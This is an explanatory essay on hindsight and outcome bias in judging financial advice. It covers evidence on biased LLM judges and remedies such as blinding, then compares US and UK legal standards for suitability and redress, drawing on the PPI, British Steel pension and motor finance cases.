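None of these studies tests outcome bias, which isn't among the 30 biases that Malberg and colleagues covered. Some studies come close, but so far none seems to have tested it directly by having LLM judges grade the same advice with good and bad outcomes.

The closest evidence comes from Toubia and colleagues, who built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 mini that person's other survey answers and telling it to respond as that person would. The twins also answered the bypass question, and all of them approved of the physician's decision, with no significant difference between the version that ended well and the one in which the patient died.

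The equal ratings do not show that the model was unbiased. It was imitating other people rather than giving its own verdict, and the ratings were bunched at the favourable end of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The twins were also unusually trusting of medicine. Only 4% of them refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while about 45% of the real participants did. And because the fatal operation was the safer one, a grader who ignored results should have rated it higher. Equal ratings would fit a grader who ignored both risk and result, or one who considered both and let them cancel out.

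Research has found that LLM judges have a related fault when marking reasoning. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "fallacy oversight" among judges' biases, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as ignoring errors in the steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Its example is an answer that reaches a true conclusion for a bad reason, arguing that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. A judge with this bias would presumably give good marks to the assistant that put a saver's whole pension into one technology company, as long as the company thrived. That is a guess, however, since the arithmetic answer is at least correct, whereas a profit doesn't show that the investment was a good idea.

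A proper test would need only a few hundred transcripts of financial advice, each in three versions: one with a good ending, one with a bad ending and one with no ending. A fresh copy of the judge would grade each version. The average difference between the grades for good and bad endings would measure outcome bias. The average size of the change from the grade given without an ending, whether up or down, would catch errors that cancel out in the first average. Some transcripts should also contain a fault that the ending exposes, such as a penalty that the assistant said wouldn't apply, because a judge should lower its grade when the ending reveals a real mistake.

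### Remedies

Telling the reviewer not to use hindsight is the most obvious remedy and also the weakest. Christian and Mazor cite studies in which hindsight bias persisted even when people were told to overcome it or paid to act as if they didn't know the outcome, so a legal rule against hindsight can't rely on the reviewer's good intentions alone. Their own results for LLMs are even more discouraging. The figures below give the average distance, in log-odds, between a model's answer and the one it gave without knowing the person's race or gender. A shift of 3.85 would turn an even chance of "yes" into a 98% chance.

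| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a version with the facts removed, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The most natural instruction, to answer as one would have without knowing, did the most damage. That finding concerns race and gender rather than investment results, and Jhang's models did reasonably well with a similar instruction. But anyone who plans to tell an LLM judge to disregard what happened to the client should first compare its grades with those of a copy that was not told the outcome.

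A better remedy for people is to make them think about what else could have happened. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history, told them which of three diagnoses was correct, and asked what probability they would have given each one beforehand. Those who also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might have been right showed the bias less often. Before grading the saver's case, a reviewer could similarly write down some of the good and bad results that the 30-year simulations produced from historical data.

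This should help a reviewer who has forgotten how uncertain the outcome looked at the time. It probably helps less with outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants were told the odds and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly.

It isn't clear that LLMs benefit from anything similar. Jhang asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, instead of a single number. At its higher setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave estimates 4.5 points closer to the result it was supposed to disregard. Its single estimates had been a little too low, so the shift wasn't clearly harmful. In a related task, where models read what had happened and then said how likely it was, the format made gpt-oss-120b about 11 points less accurate and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points more accurate. Asking models to list other ways events could have gone, rather than several estimates of one probability,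 might work better.

Hiding the result removes its influence entirely, as long as it stays hidden. This is easy to arrange with an LLM, because a reviewer can give a fresh copy only the transcript from the day of the advice. Christian and Mazor gave their models a tool for consulting a fresh copy, but GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, so whoever runs the review has to impose the blinding rather than leave it to the judge. When GPT-4.1 did consult a copy, the pronouns it used revealed the person's gender a third of the time.

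Files about advice can also reveal the outcome. If a firm reviews only complaints, the reviewer can guess that the client lost money without seeing any figures. A reviewer who remembers a crash may be able to guess from the date alone. Including files from clients who never complained would help with the first problem. The problem with dates is harder to fix, and it also affects LLMs, which may have learned from their training data what markets did next.

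Hiding the result from reviewers also hides facts that a bad result can legitimately expose. A two-stage review avoids most of this problem. The reviewer grades the transcript without knowing the result and commits to that grade. After seeing the result, the reviewer may change the grade only by naming a fact that the adviser could have known at the time. The difference between the two grades measures how much seeing the result changed the judgement. If a firm's reviewers nearly always revise downwards after losses and hardly ever after gains, its managers can see outcome bias in their own records without running an experiment.

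The surest way to keep a result from influencing a grade is to grade the advice before the result exists, as when a reviewer in 2026 grades advice whose outcome will arrive in 2048. The reviewer has to store the grade with its reasons and date, or a later reviewer who knows the result will grade the advice again. An early grade also can't catch a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares with the assistant, which only the results will expose.

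## What standard must financial advice meet, and at what date is it judged?

Courts and ombudsmen almost always grade advice after its result is known, because people complain after they lose money. American and British law both deal with this by having the reviewer judge whether the advice was good enough on the day it was given.

Most of these rules apply only to licensed firms and people in a formal position of trust, so they usually don't cover a general-purpose chatbot. To see how they work, suppose a regulated adviser advised the saver in 2026, and she moved her $100,000 from cash into the worldwide share fund.

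### Prudence in American law

The oldest American test comes from trust law. A trustee looks after money for someone else, and in *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830) a Massachusetts court told trustees to copy how prudent people manage their own money for the long term. Most states now use some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints it with the drafters' comments. Under section 8, a trustee's compliance depends on the "facts and circumstances existing at the time" of the decision, not on hindsight. The drafters describe the standard as "ex ante, not ex post" and explain that trustees "are not insurers".

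States have adjusted the wording. The New Hampshire General Court's *564-B:9-905 Reviewing Compliance* adds that a court must judge the trustee's conduct, not the return, and that trailing a financial index isn't evidence of a breach. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* keeps the reference to facts existing at the time but omits the words about hindsight. This probably changes little, since a court judging a 2026 decision on the facts existing then can't consider a crash in 2029.

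Under the rest of the model law, a prudent trustee checks the relevant facts, keeps costs reasonable, diversifies unless there is a special reason not to, and chooses a level of risk that fits the purpose of the trust. Courts assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio. A trustee who put everything into one technology company would almost certainly fail this test even if the company thrived. The drafters reasoned that investors can expect a higher return for owning risky companies, but not for owning too few companies.

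The law also judges prudence by comparing a trustee with others in the same position, so what counts as prudent changes over time. The drafters note that trustees once thought long-term bonds ideal and shares too risky, until inflation exposed a danger in bonds that they hadn't anticipated. A trustee who bought those bonds when the whole profession recommended them would normally meet the standard. That is fair to the trustee, but it makes mistakes that the profession shares hard to catch under the law.

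Workplace pensions have their own statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). It requires fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in the interest of others, such as the committee that picks the funds in a company's 401(k), to act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters "under the circumstances then prevailing". The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) sets out how regulators and courts have interpreted this standard. Under a 1979 regulation, fiduciaries must give appropriate consideration to the facts they know or should know are relevant, and act accordingly. This includes comparing an investment's possible losses and gains with those of available alternatives that carry similar risks.

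The department quotes decisions from seven federal appeals courts, dating from 1990 to 2023, that treat prudence as a matter of process. One court described the duty as "prudence, not prescience". The department chose these quotations to support a rule intended to reduce lawsuits against fiduciaries, so they aren't a neutral sample. But so many courts have taken this view that the basic point is fairly secure.

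The proposed rule is more contentious. An employer would be presumed to have acted prudently if it properly considered six factors before adding a fund to its 401(k) menu: performance, fees, liquidity (how easily savers can get their money out), valuation, benchmarks and complexity. According to *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), the final version reached the White House for review on 5 November 2026, but the government hadn't yet released the text.

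Employers may document all six factors without learning much about the investment. Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO found no consensus on whether private equity outperforms public shares after accounting for risk and fees, and no agreed benchmark for judging it. An employer could therefore study performance and benchmarks conscientiously and still have little basis for a decision. A court that defers to the employer's process needs to check whether that process could have led the employer to reject the investment.

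### The best-interest test for brokers

Brokers buy and sell investments for customers and usually earn money from each transaction, which gives them a reason to recommend more transactions. To address this, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted *Regulation Best Interest* (2019). It requires a broker to understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation, consider them in light of the customer's circumstances, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The broker should also consider reasonable alternatives that the firm offers. The SEC evaluates whether the broker met this standard "as of the time of the recommendation (and not in hindsight)". The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* applies the same timing to investment advisers, who typically have a longer relationship with the client.

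A grader who looks at recommendations one by one can miss the harm they do together. The SEC requires a broker who recommends a series of trades to have a reasonable basis for believing that they aren't excessive when taken together, even if each would be acceptable on its own. If the saver's broker had switched her between similar funds every few months, each switch might have looked harmless while the combined charges reduced her pension.

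### British suitability rules, step by step

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, has the most detailed of these tests. Its *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* requires investment advice to be suitable for the client and sets out what the firm has to do.

The firm starts with the client's finances, including her income, assets, regular commitments and ability to bear losses. It then asks about her objectives, such as what the money is for, how long she wants to invest it, and how much risk she is willing to take. Her ability to bear losses is easy to confuse with her willingness to risk them. Bailey (2020), in *How to assess the client’s knowledge and experience?*, describes risk tolerance as the degree of volatility a client will accept, and capacity for loss as how far she relies on the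 investment for income or capital. If a saver is untroubled by a 40% fall but has no other pension, her risk tolerance is high but her capacity for loss is low, and a firm that recorded only her tolerance would miss the more important fact.

The firm must also find out what the client knows about investing and whether she can understand the risks. It must ask questions she is likely to understand and take reasonable steps to spot inconsistencies, as when someone claims to have no debts but lists a monthly loan payment. It can rely on her answers unless it knows or ought to know that they are plainly wrong, incomplete or out of date. Without the necessary information, it must not make a recommendation. The assistant in the earlier example asked nothing before recommending a single technology company, so it would fail this requirement whatever the company's merits.

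The firm must understand the investments it selects from, including their costs and risks, and assess whether an equivalent one could meet the client's needs. If no investment suits her, it must not recommend any. If it tells her to switch from one investment to another, it must be reasonably able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Although this wording seems to require a result, firms presumably have to read it as referring to *expected* costs and benefits, as the matching rule for insurance-based investments does, because nobody can show in 2026 what a switch will have earned by 2048.

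The firm normally gives the client a suitability report before the transaction. The report must explain how the recommendation fits her circumstances, including how long she will invest, what she knows, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss. The firm keeps the report and records the date and time of the advice and the name of the investment, so a later reviewer need not rely only on the client's and adviser's memories. The firm is equally responsible for the advice's suitability when software produces some or all of it.

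The tests in COBS 9A mainly concern what the firm knew or should have found out before it made the recommendation, though the chapter doesn't mention hindsight. For advice outside these rules, the FCA's *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability* requires a firm to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its recommendation is suitable, which makes it even clearer that the firm isn't promising a result.

### What counts as a good outcome under the Consumer Duty

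Since July 2023 the FCA has also applied the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The four outcomes it covers are the design of products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support. Firms can largely control all four, and investment returns aren't included, so the duty is less outcome-based than its wording suggests.

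The Duty also requires firms to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA limits the second requirement to harm that a firm could reasonably have foreseen at the time. A firm that recommended shares in 2026 can't rely on that limit alone, because anyone could foresee that shares might fall, and about one investor in eight lost buying power in the 30-year simulations. Its better defence is that some risks are part of the product, and the FCA doesn't hold a firm responsible for those if the firm reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted them. After a crash, a firm is in a strong position if it told the saver about the one-in-eight figure, but not if it made the same recommendation and told her that shares always recover.

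Firms must also monitor their customers' outcomes and deal with any problems they find. This is a sensible use of results, because a cluster of bad outcomes can prompt a firm to investigate, even though it doesn't show whether any particular customer received bad advice.

### Targeted support

Individual assessments are expensive. A&O Shearman's *FCA PS25/22* (2025) cites an FCA estimate that fewer than one in ten people get regulated financial advice. The FCA's answer is targeted support, a new service starting on 6 April 2026. A firm defines a segment of consumers in a similar situation, designs a ready-made suggestion for them, and offers it to people who match. For example, a firm might suggest a diversified share fund to people in their forties who keep all of a pension in cash and don't expect to need it for 20 years.

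The ordinary suitability rules don't apply, and the firm doesn't have to assess each person separately. It must still withhold the suggestion from anyone for whom it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable. For example, if the saver's bank can see that she is behind on a credit card, it may have to withhold the suggestion about the share fund.

Firms worried that the Financial Ombudsman Service would judge their suggestions years later by how markets had done. In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the ombudsman tried to reassure them with a *Joint Statement on Targeted Support*, which says suitability is "a point in time assessment and is not judged with the benefit of ...". That sentence covers only targeted support, so firms can't cite it as a general promise about investment advice. The ombudsman also still decides each complaint by what is fair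 and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking the FCA's rules into account. The law firm A&O Shearman welcomed the statement as a goodwill gesture but doubted how much it would help, since the ombudsman won't want to commit itself before it sees the cases.

A firm assesses suitability when it specifies the suggestion for a customer segment, which may be months before a particular customer sees it. If a firm writes a suggestion in April 2026 and a saver receives it in March 2027, a reviewer would judge the suggestion's design by what the firm knew in April 2026 and its match to the saver by what the firm knew about her in March 2027. The Consumer Duty's monitoring requirement should discourage firms from continuing to use a suggestion that no longer makes sense.

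A firm offering targeted support can also do everything right and still give someone the wrong suggestion. Suppose 10,000 people match the segment and 300 of them have expensive debts that the firm has no reason to know about. Those 300 should pay off their debts first, and an adviser giving full advice would probably have told them so. The firm hasn't necessarily broken any rule, because it designed the suggestion for the group. The FCA has accepted some of these errors to reach people who would otherwise get no help.

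### Breach, causation and loss

Before deciding whether an adviser should pay after a market fall, a court has to determine whether the adviser breached a duty, whether the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Suppose the worldwide fund falls 30% by 2029 and the saver's $100,000 becomes $70,000.

If the adviser checked her circumstances, explained the risk and recommended the fund for money she wouldn't need until 2048, there was probably no breach. Without a breach, her claim fails regardless of the other two questions, and she is owed nothing for the $30,000 she has lost on paper.

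If she had instead told the adviser in 2026 that she would need $40,000 for a house deposit in 2029, the advice to put everything into the fund would have been a breach at the time it was given, whatever the market did next. An adviser who took her plans into account would have left the $40,000 in cash and moved only the other $60,000.

Causation depends on what she would have done with proper advice. Since she raised the deposit herself, she would probably have kept that money in cash. But if her emails show that she had already decided to put all of it into the same fund and only wanted help with the forms, the breach may have made no difference. A reviewer should treat her account carefully, even if she is honest, because hindsight bias may have convinced her she would have stayed in cash.

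ERISA, the American pension law, holds fiduciaries liable for losses *resulting from* a breach, so a loss that merely follows a breach is not enough. In a 1985 case, Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote that he knew of no case in which a trustee who found prudent investments through prayer, astrology or luck had been held liable for losses on them because he failed to investigate. That failure might not have caused the losses, since a careful trustee might have bought the same investments.

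The loss must also be of a kind that the duty was meant to prevent. In a 1996 decision on negligent valuations, Britain's highest court used the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee, for which the doctor isn't liable. If the adviser's only mistake was to overlook that the fund charged 0.9% a year when an equivalent one charged 0.3%, the saver could expect to recover roughly $1,500 in extra charges over three years, but not the $30,000 market fall.

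A court needs to know how markets performed only when it calculates the loss. In the house-deposit case, it would compare what the saver has with what she would have had if she had received suitable advice. The table assumes that cash earned 3% a year.

| Share fund, 2026 to 2029 | What she has | What suitable advice would have left | Loss from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 30% | $70,000 | $85,700 | $15,700 |
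| Unchanged | $100,000 | $103,700 | $3,700 |
| Up 30% | $130,000 | $121,700 | None: she is $8,300 ahead |

The adviser commits the same breach in every row. After the 30% fall, the client recovers about half of the $30,000, because $60,000 belonged in the fund and would have fallen anyway. After the 30% rise, the careless advice has left her better off, so she has nothing to claim. What an adviser must pay for the same mistake therefore depends heavily on the market, and a regulator that wants to deter the mistake can't rely on claims from clients who lost money.

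The valuation date can matter just as much. Suppose the house purchase fell through and she kept the whole sum invested until 2032, when the fund stood 20% above its 2026 level. She would have $120,000, compared with about $119,800 under suitable advice, and the loss would have disappeared.

The table also assumes that everyone agrees what suitable advice would have been, which makes the counterfactual look easier to establish than it usually is. If she could reasonably have held shares, bonds or a mixture, somebody has to choose which of these to use as the comparison. In *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1985), another American pension case, the court held that if several alternatives were equally plausible, it should assume the most profitable one. This resolves the uncertainty against the party that breached its duty, which seems fair, but identifying the most profitable alternative requires the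 same knowledge of later markets that the court had to ignore when it decided whether there was a breach.

According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Enhanced Standard of Conduct*, the SEC didn't intend Regulation Best Interest to give customers a new right to sue. The SEC can act against a broker who breaches the rule, but a customer who wants her money back needs another legal basis.

### When an adviser has to look again

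The saver's circumstances will change over 22 years, so advice that suited her in 2026 may not suit her in 2041. Whether anyone has to tell her depends on who advised her.

| Source of the advice or decision | Duty to revisit it |
|---|---|
| US trustee | Yes, for as long as the trustee manages the money |
| US workplace pension fiduciary | Yes, it must monitor the funds it has selected |
| US investment adviser | Generally yes |
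| US broker | None under Regulation Best Interest |
| UK investment adviser | At least yearly if the firm provides periodic assessments |
| UK targeted support | No ongoing suitability assessment |

Before advising a client, a British firm must tell her whether it will provide periodic assessments. Its suitability report must alert her if the investment is likely to need reviewing. A saver may have forgotten that warning by 2027, but if she ignores it, she may have no one to blame in 2048.

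Trustees have the broadest continuing duty in the table. The model law extends it to investments that were proper when the trustee bought them but later became improper, though it sets no deadline for selling them. An influential 1959 summary of trust law treated a sale within a year as ordinarily reasonable, but its 1992 successor dropped that rule.

A duty to review the advice also changes which facts count. Nobody should use the 2029 crash to judge the 2026 advice, but an adviser who reviews her savings in the autumn of 2029 has to take it into account. The crash alone might not require a change, since she would still be 19 years from retirement. If she had also lost her job and started living on her savings, her capacity for loss would be much lower, and leaving everything in shares could be a breach in 2029 even though buying them in 2026 was sound. Selling everything in a panic could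 also be a breach. With yearly reviews, a grader in 2048 would have about twenty further decisions to judge, each by what the adviser knew that year.

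## When is a past sale mis-selling, and when is the label hindsight?

Mis-selling means selling or recommending a product in breach of the duties the firm owed the customer at the time, whether or not the product lost money. Firms accused of it often reply that their critics are relying on hindsight, and they are right if the critics have nothing else. But people use "hindsight" for three different complaints, and a firm can be right about one and wrong about the others.

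A firm may complain that a reviewer judged old advice by facts learned later, such as the 2029 crash in the saver's case. It may also complain that the reviewer used a standard written later. For example, if regulators decide in 2035 that advisers must show every client a chart of the worst 20-year results on record, an adviser who showed no chart in 2026 didn't break that rule. Or the firm may complain that the reviewer examined only the sales that lost money.

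Judging a sale by later facts or standards can produce the wrong verdict. Reviewing only the sales that ended in losses could still produce the right verdict on each one, but like the complaints file described earlier, it wouldn't show how common bad advice was.

### Payment protection insurance and standards written later

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan repayments if she fell ill or lost her job. British banks sold tens of millions of policies, usually alongside a loan or credit card, and many buyers could never have made a successful claim. Redundancy cover was nearly useless for a self-employed plumber, and many policies excluded illnesses the buyer already had.

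A reviewer doesn't need later facts to fault the bank for selling the plumber redundancy cover, because it could have asked him how he earned his living. But a bank didn't mis-sell a policy just because the buyer kept her job and never claimed.

In August 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, told firms how to assess PPI complaints and listed common failings in past sales. It relied partly on its Principles for Businesses, a short list of general duties such as treating customers fairly. The British Bankers' Association challenged the FSA and the Financial Ombudsman Service in the High Court over the standards for judging these sales, and lost in April 2011.

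The banks argued that a firm that followed the FSA's detailed rules on selling insurance had done what the regulator asked, and that the FSA was now using the Principles to add duties to sales made years earlier. Mr Justice Ouseley disagreed. He held that the Principles had applied all along and that the detailed rules were particular applications of them, so following the rules didn't excuse a firm from following the Principles.

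The banks also argued that customers couldn't sue over a breach of a Principle alone, so a firm couldn't owe them compensation for one. The judge replied that Parliament had given the ombudsman a broader test than the courts use, and that an ombudsman deciding what was fair could hardly ignore the regulator's most basic requirements. The banks also said the FSA should have used its statutory power to set up a redress scheme, which came with more safeguards for firms. The judge held that this power didn't stop the FSA from using its other powers.

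The banks decided not to appeal and eventually paid customers more than £38 billion. The ruling is easy to accept in the plumber's case, since any competent bank could have worked out that selling him useless cover was unfair. It is less easy to accept where the breach is harder to foresee. The duty to be fair applied on the day of every sale, but it doesn't specify exactly what a firm must disclose, and a firm may learn what the duty required only when a regulator or judge spells it out years later.

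In 2006 Susan Plevin borrowed £34,000 and paid a premium of £5,780 for payment protection insurance (PPI). Nobody told her that 71.8% of the premium went on commission, and the FSA's detailed rules didn't require anyone to. In 2011 the Court of Appeal decided in another case, *Harrison v Black Horse*, that a lender hadn't acted unfairly by not disclosing an even larger commission, largely because it had followed the rules. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* (2014). It reasoned that the rules set a minimum standard of conduct, while under the Consumer Credit Act courts consider the broader question of whether the relationship between lender and borrower was unfair.

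Lenders could reasonably complain about the timing. The Act's fairness test came into force in 2007, after Plevin took out her loan, though Parliament had deliberately extended it to older loans still running. A lender that read the Court of Appeal's 2011 judgment would have concluded that it was safe. A grader can accept that Plevin deserved compensation without concluding that everyone who sold a policy like hers should have known better.

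### British Steel and advice that was bad but cost nothing

In 2017, as part of a restructuring, the workers in British Steel's pension scheme had to choose between a guaranteed income for life and a lump sum to invest themselves. The guaranteed income would come from either a new scheme or the national safety net for failed pension schemes. Nearly 8,000 workers took the lump sum, which was often worth several hundred thousand pounds. The law required most of them to get regulated advice first, and many advisers were paid only if the client took the lump sum.

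When the FCA reviewed files on these transfers, it found that about 46% of the advice was unsuitable, compared with 17% in the transfers it had reviewed elsewhere. It was applying an existing standard. In its 2017 guidance, the FCA had already told advisers to assume that a transfer like this was unsuitable unless they could clearly show that it was in the client's interests. A steelworker with no other savings and no investing experience was a poor candidate for a transfer, regardless of how markets later performed.

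The FCA introduced one relevant standard later, in 2020, when it banned most arrangements in which advisers were paid only if the client transferred their pension. A reviewer of advice given in 2017 can't count the fee arrangement as a breach of that ban, but can still ask whether the fee distorted the advice, because advisers already had a duty to manage conflicts of interest.

Under a redress scheme that began in February 2023, firms had to review their advice to clients who had never complained, including clients whose investments had done well. The objection that reviews examine only losing sales is therefore also weak here.

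But clients who had received unsuitable advice could still get no compensation. To calculate it, a firm estimated the current cost of replacing the guaranteed income the steelworker had given up, then subtracted the value of his invested pension. If the pension was worth more than the replacement cost, he had no loss to compensate.

The cost of a guaranteed income depends heavily on interest rates. Suppose a steelworker gave up £10,000 a year, rising with inflation, which he would have received for 22 years starting now. If safe investments return r a year after inflation, the sum needed to replace that income is

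cost = £10,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^−22) / r

When r is low, the money set aside earns little, so more of it is needed to replace the income. Suppose his invested pension is worth £220,000 regardless of interest rates.

| Safe return after inflation | Cost of replacing the income | Value of his pension | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% a year | £280,000 | £220,000 | £60,000 |
| +1% a year | £197,000 | £220,000 | None |

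The example is invented and the real calculation has more parts, but returns on inflation-linked British government bonds did rise by roughly this much between 2021 and 2023. So if two colleagues received the same bad advice on the same day, one could have been awarded £60,000 in 2021 and the other nothing in 2023.

As in the house-deposit case, later facts changed the size of the loss but not the judgment of the advice. In the British Steel cases, those facts mostly helped the advisers, so a case that ended without compensation is not evidence that the advice was fine.

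A steelworker who received no compensation may still have lost something. He was £23,000 ahead on paper, but he had spent several years exposed to a risk that he probably shouldn't have been taking, and he was still exposed to it unless he used the money to buy a guaranteed income. The calculation leaves out that risk if things turn out well. This is defensible for compensation, but it makes compensation a poor measure of how good the advice was.

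### Motor finance and rulings that change

The motor finance scandal is about commission and disclosure more than advice. When a British car dealer arranged a loan for a customer, the lender usually paid the dealer a commission. Under some arrangements the dealer could set the customer's interest rate, and earned more by setting it higher. The FCA banned these arrangements in January 2021, but by then customers had been signing loans under them for years without knowing how the dealer was paid.

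In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three car buyers, holding that the dealers had owed them a duty of loyalty when arranging their loans. This made lenders liable for commission that the buyers hadn't properly known about and agreed to. In August 2025 the Supreme Court overturned most of that ruling. It reasoned that the dealers were trying to sell cars at a profit and hadn't promised to put the customers' interests first.

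One of the three, Marcus Johnson, still won, because the Supreme Court found that his relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act. The commission was about £1,650, or 55% of what he paid for the credit. His paperwork also gave the impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The court ordered the lender to pay him the commission plus interest.

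Lenders could reasonably complain that the standard kept changing. The Court of Appeal's ruling exposed them to claims on a huge number of old loans for nine months, until the Supreme Court removed most of that exposure. In theory neither court changed the law, since judges are supposed to declare what it already required, but a lender in 2017 couldn't have known which view would win. Johnson's case is easier, because an honest lender would have known without a Supreme Court judgment that its paperwork shouldn't mislead a customer.

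In March 2026, the FCA set up an industry-wide compensation scheme for motor finance agreements made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. According to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026), the FCA estimates that about 12.1 million of these agreements qualify. It expected lenders to pay £7.5 billion if about 75% of eligible customers took part, or roughly £830 per agreement. Administration would cost another £1.6 billion.

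Later facts hardly matter in these cases because a customer who paid too much interest was worse off from the start, however well the car ran. Nobody can find out what rate each customer would have paid if the dealer had no reason to raise it, so the scheme estimates losses using an average. For agreements from April 2014 onwards, it assumes a rate 17% lower than the one the customer paid, and for earlier agreements, 21% lower. On a four-year loan of £10,000 at 10% a year, a 17% reduction brings the rate down to 8.3% and saves about £360 in interest.

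In November 2026, while preparing to defend the scheme in court, the FCA discovered that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17% figure. According to Business Quarter, the FCA first assessed that the correction would move the figure by less than one percentage point and change compensation by less than £10 on average. A small change can matter more to people near a cut-off. Auto Express' *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* reports that the scheme excludes customers who overpaid by less than £120 or £150, depending on the date of the agreement. The campaign group Consumer Voice fears that lenders have wrongly told some people that their overpayments fall below the cut-off.

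As of late November 2026, most customers were still waiting for payment. Consumer Voice and the finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole have all challenged the scheme, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it in July and is due to hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, though the FCA's errors may affect the timetable. ABC Money's *FCA sets rules for car finance settlement offers* (2026) reports that the FCA expects payments in 2027 if the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals. Otherwise, payments could be delayed until 2028 or later.

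Barclays had begun offering some customers a settlement in the meantime. The amount is final for a customer who accepts, whether the tribunal's decision would have given her more or less. In a poll of 590 people who had complained or were thinking about it, 61% said they would accept an offer in line with the scheme. Accepting could be sensible for someone who needs the money now, even if waiting turns out to pay more. However, LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors* reports that the FCA has asked Barclays to pause its offers while it works through the errors.

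### The reform of the "fair and reasonable" test

The Financial Ombudsman Service must decide each complaint by what is, in the ombudsman's opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". In 2011 the banks objected to the freedom this wording gives the Service, and firms have continued to argue that it leaves them unsure which standard an ombudsman will apply to an old sale.

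The government broadly agreed with them. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (March 2026) sets out a plan to change the law. If a firm has met its obligations under the FCA rules relevant to part of a complaint, the ombudsman will have to find that it acted fairly and reasonably on that part. The ombudsman will have to use the rules that applied at the time, and ask the FCA for its view if a rule is ambiguous. The FCA will normally have 30 days to respond.

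Those changes need an Act of Parliament, but the ombudsman could make others sooner by amending its own rules. The FCA's joint consultation paper of 16 March, *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), proposed two changes to DISP 3.6.4R, the rule that lists what an ombudsman takes into account. The first would make clear that only the standards of the time apply. The second would remove from the list "good industry practice", meaning how good firms behaved at the time, even where no rule required it.

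Most of the 92 responses that touched on timing did not object to the first proposal. Many firms also supported the second, but consumer groups and charities thought it would make it harder to deal with harm that the rules at the time did not cover, such as new kinds of fraud. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), a policy statement published in August, adopted the change on timing and kept good industry practice until Parliament has considered the issue.

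Since 1 October 2026, DISP 3.6.4R has required ombudsmen to consider the relevant law, regulators' rules and guidance, and codes of practice as they stood "at the time of the act or omission complained of". Where appropriate, they also consider what was good industry practice then. The previous version specified timing only for industry practice.

The new wording applies to every current and future complaint, including those about sales made long before October 2026. This means a rule against retrospective standards is itself being applied retrospectively, but the ombudsman says the change is "clarificatory only" because it never applied new standards to old events. If so, the amendment should make little difference to its decisions. If the firms were right that it did apply new standards, some customers with complaints already under way will now lose when they would previously have won.

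In its policy statement explaining the rule, the ombudsman says it will take into account *only* the listed standards, but the word "only" doesn't appear in the rule itself. Since the law still requires ombudsmen to consider all the circumstances, a customer could argue that they can look beyond the listed standards.

The reform mainly addresses the objection that sales are judged by standards written later. It doesn't stop sales that lost money from being over-represented among complaints, and another of the October changes could make this slightly worse. An ombudsman may now dismiss a complaint about investment performance without considering its merits. Mondaq's *Modernising The Redress System* (2026) notes that the ombudsman has brought back an old ground for dismissal. The ombudsman can turn the saver away if her only grievance is that her fund fell by 30%, but that ground shouldn't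 apply if she says her adviser never asked when she would need the money, because that is a complaint about the advice.

The ombudsman may also dismiss a complaint if the customer hasn't suffered financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. It first proposed the wording "material financial loss", but dropped "material" because a sum that is trivial to one household can matter a great deal to another. This ground for dismissal makes sense for a service that exists to settle disputes, but it also means that someone who was told to put her whole pension into one technology company, and got rich as a result, may never get a ruling on the advice.

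### Can a firm follow the rules and still treat a customer unfairly?

Firms reasonably argue that they need to know which standard they will have to meet so that they can train staff, price products and set money aside for claims. A lender that relied on the Court of Appeal's 2011 view of PPI commissions learned three years later that this view was wrong. Certainty also benefits customers if it makes firms more willing to help people who can't afford full advice, though it is hard to know how much more willing firms would be.

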